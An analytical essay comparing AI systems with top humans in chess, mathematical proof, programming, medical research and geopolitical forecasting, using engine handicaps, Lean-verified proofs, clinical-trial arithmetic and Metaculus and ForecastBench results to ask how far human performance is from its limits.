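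These results show that humans are far from perfect, but we can't tell exactly how far from the size of the handicap. When every move loses against a perfect opponent, perfect play gives no reason to prefer one move to another, so Leela has to choose moves that make a human go wrong. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also fails to exploit an opponent who plays rock too often. Alexander treats the handicap as a minimum distance between top humans and optimal play, which is reasonable as a rough guide. However, the handicap depends on the engine's skill at provoking human errors as well as on how many errors humans make. It rose sharply in 2024 because Leela's developers trained for it, while human chess hardly changed.

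Nobody can directly measure how far a player is from perfect play, because nobody knows what perfect play looks like. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, note that even the best engines can't determine the optimal move in the large majority of positions. The exceptions are endings with very few pieces, which computers have worked out completely, and positions where the engine can see a forced checkmate or draw.

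Frequent draws between engines are a clue that is easy to misread. In the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish and its opponent drew 81 games out of 100. In the 2026 final they drew only 36, according to the results table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The organisers choose the opening moves, and a commenter in *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026) attributes the growing number of wins to openings that favour one side more heavily, so the fall in draws doesn't mean that engines are getting worse. In that division, White won all 89 of the games that ended in a win on the board.

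Most experts think perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, frequent draws from level openings suggest that the best engines seldom make a mistake large enough to change the result. But an extra pawn is often not enough to win, so an engine can repeatedly choose the second-best move and still draw. Two engines may also draw because neither finds a win that a perfect player would.

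Draws also limit how high a rating can rise, as chance does in poker. A perfect player that won a tenth of its games against Stockfish and drew the rest would score 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Engines may be close to the highest rating possible in games from level positions, even if their play is still some way from perfect.

There is no sign yet that chess engines have stopped improving. In their release notes, Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 Elo points for version 17, 46 for version 18 and 44 for version 19. They measured each gain in their own tests against the previous version, where 46 points means scoring about 57 per cent. The gains can't be added to human ratings, but they would be shrinking faster if Stockfish had almost no room left to improve on those tests.

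### What more computation buys

A 2018 post by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. The ratings rose in roughly a straight line, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially, so each equal gain in rating required multiplying the computation by some factor.

The structure of search explains much of this. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, so multiplying computing power by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of moves to the search depth. If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. Better software helps in the same way as faster hardware. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster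 than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

The Princeton post treats this as an example of diminishing returns, and uses it to question whether machines that design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point lead multiplies the ratio of expected points won to points lost by ten. If every doubling of computation added 60 Elo points (an invented number), ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation, would add 600. That would turn an even match into one where the stronger side scores about 32 points for every point it loses.

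Whether the returns diminish therefore depends on what we want from them. Someone who only needs to win gets nearly all the benefit from a few hundred points, and further gains are worth little. The straight line on the graph doesn't show how much a similar gain would be worth in a task where people care about something other than winning.

### Is chess only a matter of computation?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' dominance at chess to speed. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov fits that explanation well. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using an evaluation function its designers had written largely by hand. Kasparov understood chess better, but he could calculate far fewer positions.

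The handicap matches also show how much time pressure hurts humans. Kaufman estimates that a strong human with an extra rook plays about 600 rating points better in ninety-minute games than in three-minute games. Liang also did better in slower games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of the blitz games, in which he had an extra knight. His overall score was one win, seven draws and six losses, so he won one and drew three of the slower games.

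Engines have also become much better at judging positions, so speed can't be the whole explanation. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. It won with far less search because its neural network made it better at choosing which moves to examine and judging who was ahead. Stockfish's developers later replaced their handwritten rules for judging positions with a trained network. Those rules contained much of what masters had learned about chess, so their replacement suggests that human judgement also had plenty of room to improve.

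This is consistent with the label "computational limit" if we define it broadly. AlphaZero used powerful processors to evaluate each position, so evaluating fewer positions did not mean less calculation. Its evaluations also drew on millions of practice games, and the network in effect stores what it learned from them. Everything it needed followed from the rules of chess, so it required no observations of the world.

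But the label is misleading if it suggests that machines only do quickly what humans do slowly. Machines also surpassed people at judging a position at a glance, which feels to a grandmaster more like taste or experience than arithmetic. So people may be far from the limit even at tasks that depend on judgement. For tasks such as writing, it is harder to tell whether a machine can get feedback as clear and plentiful as the result of a chess game.

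Strittmatter and colleagues studied more than 100,000 moves by professionals in about 2,000 tournament games from 2014 to 2017. They compared each human move with the move chosen by an engine limited to roughly human strength, and used a much stronger engine to judge both. Players who were short of time departed from the limited engine's choice more often and played worse. Players who already had an advantage also tended to do worse when they departed from it. This tendency may help Leela recover from a missing piece.

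Faster moves, however, were better on average, even though they differed more often from the engine's choice. Strittmatter and colleagues take this as a sign of good intuition. It suggests that strong players rely on more than step-by-step calculation. It doesn't mean that players would improve by hurrying, since people naturally move faster when they recognise what a position requires.

### What engines still misjudge

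The clearest weakness of engines is the *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side can't make progress but can't lose either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. Black can move the king back and forth, and a beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. The evaluation becomes accurate only when the search gets close enough to the point where fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw. Leela does no better on such positions, according to the essay.

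Search is poorly suited to this problem. A person who notices that no plan can work doesn't need to examine the moves one by one. The engine examines a huge number of harmless moves, and its evaluation stays high after each one because of the extra pieces. Some composed puzzles cause a similar difficulty because their solutions are hundreds of moves long but follow a pattern that humans can recognise.

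Fortresses also occur in real games, though rarely. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes one from an engine final, with a queen against a rook, which Stockfish evaluated as a win for a while. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes tests in games between versions of the program, and a commenter on the essay says that detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The weakness may therefore reflect the developers' priorities more than the limits of what a program could do.

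Closed positions, where pawns block each other and little can move, are another traditional weakness of chess engines. Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by reaching such positions. Leela was a knight down, so this doesn't show that a grandmaster could do the same on equal terms.

These weaknesses leave a small role for a human partner, though that role was much larger in the early 2000s. In 2005, two American amateurs won an online tournament that allowed engines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used them. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to analyse and which engine to trust. Engines have since improved so much that a partner who overrules one will usually make the move worse. The partner now helps only by recognising the few positions where the engine is wrong and accepting its moves in the rest.

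It is hard to say when human help stopped making a difference. Correspondence chess is the natural place to look, since players have days for each move and may use engines. But nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so even a human who slightly improved the engine's moves would win few extra games.

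## Where do mathematics, programming and medical research fall?

Chess programs could learn from millions of practice games because each game ended in a result that nobody had to judge. Mathematics and parts of programming have a similar advantage. Medical research mostly lacks it, because finding out whether a treatment works can take years. These three fields are therefore a good test of Narayanan's claim that most tasks aren't like chess.

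### Why cheap checking helps machines

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can confirm within a minute that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Such problems suit machines because a machine can try many answers and keep only those that pass the check.

If an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one in 300 attempts. An automatic checker can pick out a correct proof, which makes the system nearly as useful as one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on its first attempt, apart from the extra computation. If there is no checker, someone has to search the 300 attempts for the three or so that are correct.

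Mathematicians have already had this problem. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the first round of First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI models. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight, but they also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". The mistakes were hard to spot because a model would cite a published theorem as though it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial error deep in a tedious calculation.

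A large lead requires headroom as well as easy checking, and noughts and crosses has no headroom. It can also be easy to check that an answer is valid but hard to check that it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long, and anyone with the map data could confirm its length. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so the headroom was at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one per cent. Proving that it was zero took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Nobody has a comparable bound on how good essays or election forecasts can be.

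### What formal proof checking adds

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in. Some of those steps turn out to be wrong. Lean, a programming language for proofs, doesn't allow gaps. The author writes the theorem and the whole argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules, starting from a few axioms.

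This makes it possible to check proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many people considered it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

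The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code ran without errors and used two independent tools to check that it proved exactly this statement. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, in case one had a fault. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

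AI systems can also use Lean while they search for a proof. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* describes a simple program in which a language model proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. The program solved the same open problems as a more elaborate system, but at greater cost on the hardest ones. Developers can also train models on the results of Lean's checks, much as chess programs learn from the results of games against themselves.

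### How far has AI got in mathematics?

Test scores have risen most sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best AI score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from the AI company OpenAI, scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

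A score near 100 per cent shows little about how far machines are ahead. Epoch could use only problems that somebody had already solved, and a system far more capable than Astra could score only a little higher. Open problems are a better test because no human has solved them.

Success rates are much lower on open problems. The system in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In a separate run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems.

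A success rate of 3 per cent is more impressive than it looks, because humans had solved none of the problems. But Erdős posed over a thousand, and some have received little attention. AI may have solved one of those only because nobody had spent a few hours on it before.

The largest collection of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 groups. If each corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made significant progress on about one in eleven.

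It is still unclear how many of these results are correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of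 problem are still too hard for it.

The model's success with famous problems makes it less likely that AI is solving only neglected ones. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 *agents*, copies of an AI system that work on a task by themselves, spent 88 hours on it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. One agent would need roughly a century to do that much work. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

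People still contributed to these successes. The mathematician Martin Hairer says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that human mathematicians had been getting closer to solving Navier–Stokes for years, and that everyone expected it to be the next of the great prize problems to be solved. Alpöge says he suggested combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. These results came from a human working with a machine or a machine building on human work, so they don't show how a machine would do against mathematicians starting from the same point.

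Even so, they are strong evidence that human mathematicians were far from the limit on proving theorems. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting large machine leads only in simple games with few sources of error. If that description is fair, mathematics is a serious counterexample, since it is not a simple game. But it resembles chess in the ways that matter most here. Everything a proof needs follows from the axioms, so the limit is computational, and a machine can check the result.

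Mathematics also has supposed limits that may not hold. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a central problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size, whatever the method. Computer scientists have used it in hundreds of papers to argue that certain problems can't be solved efficiently. In October OpenAI said that its system had proved the hypothesis false and that the proof had passed a check in Lean, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. The company cautioned that turning this into faster practical methods would need much more research. If the proof holds up, many accepted limits on computation depended on a false assumption.

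### What a proof checker can't judge

Lean checks that a statement follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author thinks it means. This wasn't a problem for the Riemann proof because Mathlib already had a trusted statement, but for a new result somebody has to write one and others have to examine it. Lean also can't detect borrowed ideas. According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, the mathematician Steven Miller complained that an AI proof about packing spheres reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it.

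The written explanation can also differ from the proof the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to OpenAI's paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

The value of a theorem is even harder to check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians told NPR that they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper is correct but have learned very little from it. They had wanted a proof largely to understand why fluids behave as they do.

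Important results can also go unnoticed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a long OpenAI preprint of November 2026 about multiplying matrices. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one intermediate step would settle a separate question, open since the early 1970s, about how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list. OpenAI hadn't mentioned this consequence. Nobody has yet confirmed the step, and the Lean proof doesn't fully cover it. If the step is correct, the model proved a major theorem and apparently nobody at OpenAI recognised it.

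The size of AI's lead in mathematics depends on the measure. Machines may already be far ahead in some areas in the number of theorems proved, but their lead is much smaller at present if we count only ideas that mathematicians have understood and can use, because people still have to read the results.

### Programming

Programs can be partly checked in the same way. For an app that reminds patients of hospital appointments, a computer can check that the code runs, responds within half a second, and sends a message a day before each appointment in a list of test cases. An AI system can keep rewriting the code until it passes these tests.

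Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, so no computer could try them all. A formal proof can cover every case, but only if someone has first stated exactly what the program should do. Stating this is most of the difficulty with the hospital app, because the hospital may discover only after release that patients ignore a message sent at dinner time, or that receptionists need a way to cancel reminders for someone who has died.

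The amount of code can therefore easily grow more than the amount of useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple model shows how these two figures could fit together. Suppose that writing code takes a share *f* of the work on each release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

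1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.8)

This is 1.3 when *f* is about 0.36, so the figures are consistent with writing code having originally been about a third of the work. The rest was steps such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems. The model is crude, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been useless. In this model, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent if nothing else became faster.

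The download figure is harder to interpret because people have limited time for new software, so one app's success often reduces another's. Total downloads might stay flat even if every app became much better. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same difficulty with the ability to run a successful company. Narayanan points out that success means having an advantage over competitors, and asks how an AI system could have one if the competitors can use copies of it.

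None of this shows that the best programmers are near a limit. On a task such as making an existing program faster without changing its output, a machine can check most of its own work, so a very large lead over human programmers seems possible. It is less clear how large a lead is possible in deciding what software people need, because feedback from users comes slowly.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This is plausible for tasks with quick and reliable tests. A drug trial is also a definite test, but it is too slow for a system to repeat hundreds of times.

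### Why medical research is slower

A failed proof wastes only computing time, whereas a failed drug can injure people. In the conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Narayanan treats the consequences of errors as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of collecting data. He thinks they explain why AI tools that write research reports work better than ones that do people's shopping. In medicine, they add to the argument he makes with Kapoor that society will not allow experiments on people to multiply quickly.

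Narayanan also says that AI systems that learn from games and then do well at open-ended tasks in the real world would count against his view. So would truly convincing simulations, because a system could then make its mistakes inside a computer. For example, a simulated patient that responded to drugs exactly as a real one does would make medical research much more like chess.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is far more optimistic about medicine, although he accepts that intelligence has limits. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists five factors that restrict what greater intelligence can achieve:

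- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
- Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than we can now.
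- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trial rules and their reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The first two are mostly knowledge limits, and the third is an intrinsic limit. Amodei still expects powerful AI to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in fifty to a hundred. He argues that greater intelligence makes it possible to get around most of these obstacles over time, for example by designing ways to use cells in a dish for experiments that previously required live animals. So he and Narayanan agree that the need for experiments slows research, but disagree about how many experiments a much better researcher would need.

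### Would a better learner need less data?

The AI Futures Project's point about teenage drivers is part of a broader argument about data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each observation. The Project says that predictions of decades of slow feedback assume AI will never learn more from each observation than it does now, or at least never more than humans do. It sees no reason for a limit at the human level, especially since people differ so much. It also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient a learner would have to be to extract useful social knowledge from them.

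But even a perfect learner needs enough observations to rule out luck, as a clinical trial shows. Let *p*₁ be the share of untreated patients who have a stroke during the trial and *p*₂ the share among those taking the drug. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

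If the drug reduces strokes from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, a trial needs about 3,200 people in each group to detect the effect. A cleverer analyst can't do much with results from 100 people, because luck could easily have produced the difference. If the strokes happen over five years, the trial takes five years.

But if the drug reduces strokes from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, each group needs only about 135 people. A better researcher could therefore save time by finding stronger drugs, which is one of Amodei's reasons for expecting faster trials. Researchers could also save time by choosing patients at higher risk, or by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts strokes. However, they need long trials to establish that the sign is reliable.

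It also matters whether we want one treatment sooner or more treatments in total. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Designing it instantly would reduce the total only from ten years to six. But if better design also raised the success rate in trials from one in ten drugs to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments, even though each trial took as long as before. A knowledge limit on the speed of a single project can therefore leave a lot of room to improve the output of the whole field.

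### Protein structure as a test case

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best example of a biological problem that seemed to need laboratory work but was largely solved by computation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape often means growing a crystal of the protein and studying how it scatters X-rays. Jumper and colleagues write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that determining a single structure takes months to years. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

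AlphaFold is an AI system from DeepMind, the company behind AlphaZero. In 2020, its second version entered a contest to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories had measured these structures but not yet published them. The researchers compared the predicted and measured positions of the atoms. For the backbone of the chain, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. With all the atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom.

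Biochemists had known since the 1960s that a protein's sequence alone can determine its shape, because some proteins refold by themselves after unfolding in a test tube. So the problem was always partly computational in principle, but the knowledge limit looked firm because nobody could do the calculation and the only reliable way to find a protein's shape was to measure it.

AlphaFold's success supports the AI Futures Project's argument, because AlphaFold learned much more from a public archive of structures than other researchers had with the same access. AlphaFold also comes close to what Narayanan said would change his mind, since its predictions often replace slow measurements. However, it predicts a protein's final shape and doesn't simulate the folding.

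But AlphaFold depended on half a century of experiments. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. It also compares each protein with related sequences from other species, which biologists spent decades collecting. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would otherwise spoil the fit. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences.

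The measurements are still needed to check some predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's structures directly with X-ray data and found that many matched very closely, but even some predicted with the highest confidence were wrong in places. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

This approach is harder to apply to drug trials. The Protein Data Bank pairs each sequence with a measured shape, and most proteins follow the same physical rules wherever they come from. Medicine has no comparable archive of compounds and their effects on people. Researchers have given only a tiny fraction of possible compounds to patients, and the effects depend on the dose, the disease and the patient. An AI system could learn more, perhaps much more, from existing trials, but researchers would still have to run new ones to test its predictions.

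## Are the best human forecasters close to the limit of what can be predicted?

Forecasting the news is a cleaner test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than medicine, because anyone can check the forecasts against events, usually within months. It is also one of the two areas where they made a definite prediction. They said that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best humans, and the dispute is now about whether AI will surpass them.

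Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that searches the news, divides the question into parts and combines several answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave an estimate of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources. A program from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong. We need many questions that can be settled soon to compare their accuracy.

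### How the contests work

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only yes-or-no questions. About half are *dataset questions*, which a computer generates by filling in templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. One might be whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The rest are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One might be whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June.

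Dataset questions favour machines because a good answer depends mostly on looking up how often similar things have happened. Market questions more often require judgement about an event with no close precedent. But a forecaster can score quite well on market questions by copying the crowd's estimate, so the best evidence of skill on them is scoring better than that estimate.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so today's AI systems answer different questions, and the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. For example, if an unchanging reference program has a Brier score of 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 questions, the newer questions were probably easier. A score of 0.10 on them is then less impressive than the same score on the 2024 questions. This adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

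Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving humans and machines the same questions at the same time. In its seasonal contests, ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, play against AI programs, or bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median forecast of the ten Pros and the median of the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get into the team through lucky guesses on the questions that count. If the bots gave a probability *b* to what actually happened, and the Pros gave it *h*, the bots' score is

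100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

This score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the Pros do better. If the bots forecast a 60 per cent chance of an event, the Pros forecast 66 per cent, and the event happens, the bots score −9.5.

### From a clear gap to a near tie

The original *ForecastBench* paper (2024) found that expert forecasters beat the best language model by a statistically significant margin. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). It called the gap modest. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right given the evidence, a gap of 0.02 would mean that GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. But the scores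 don't show how far anyone could improve on the superforecasters' 0.081.

Some researchers had already claimed that AI matched top humans, mostly based on backtests, in which a program answers old questions as though it didn't know the outcome. Metaculus (2026) distrusts these claims, partly because a search for background articles can turn up one that reveals the answer. In one backtest, where lower scores are better, a program scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952. But the researchers had statistically corrected the program's probabilities and not the crowd's. Without the correction, the program scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

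Stronger evidence came in July 2026, from questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

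AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no named entrant had done before. The market result is more impressive because looking up historical frequencies helps less on those questions.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. An AI that matches the median is therefore probably better than most individual superforecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so the median is a fairer test of it than an individual would be. Cassi's system also combines the forecasts of several models.

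The more serious weakness is that the human forecasts are old. The Institute planned to collect new ones from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the results yet. Until it does, the Metaculus series is the best direct comparison.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
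| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent less. Luck could easily explain both this last difference and the improvement since spring.

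The Pros' lead was clearer when forecasters were compared individually. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but according to Wilson only four did in summer. The spring results also suggest that Pros and bots make different kinds of mistake. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots were ahead on the 21 questions with a numerical answer and behind on the 9 multiple-choice ones, though these are small samples.

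In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models answering a standard prompt could pass the Pros by mid-2027. Metaculus also estimates that a good forecasting program around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. Subtracting nine months gives autumn 2026, which is close to when the bots caught up.

### The first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup

The result that attracted the most attention came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to anyone. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the summer cup on 5 September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether American states would restrict new data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning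 bot in less than 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. During the contest, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent.

The cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter. It also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which helps a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly influences who finishes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches.

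The newsletter's author also says bots do so well because a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He used to think that AI's poorer judgement would hold it back, but now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. If so, part of the limit on human forecasters is computational, and Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to treat the necessary computation as fairly straightforward.

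### Why progress might stop near the human level

Daniel Reeves expects AI to level off at or slightly above the level of the best humans at forecasting. Alexander describes Reeves's argument and replies to it in his August 2026 essay, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* In 2010, Reeves, Goel and others found that prediction markets' errors were only about 3 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport, and 6 per cent smaller for films' box-office takings.

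The models used very little information. The one for American football used home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, and the one for films used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. If people betting their own money can barely improve on these models' predictions, perhaps most of the remaining error is chance, and an AI could remove little more of it.

Alexander answers that the percentages understate the improvement. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the football error by 0.8 percentage points. Switching from the model with records to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market therefore added half as much as the records did, which is a substantial gain in a sport where much of the result is luck.

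He also argues that sport is a bad guide to world events because leagues try to make it unpredictable so that people will watch. They keep matches close by capping salaries and giving the weakest teams first choice of new players. Nobody balances wars and elections in this way. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a forecaster who always says 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros on Metaculus beat that forecaster by 0.13.

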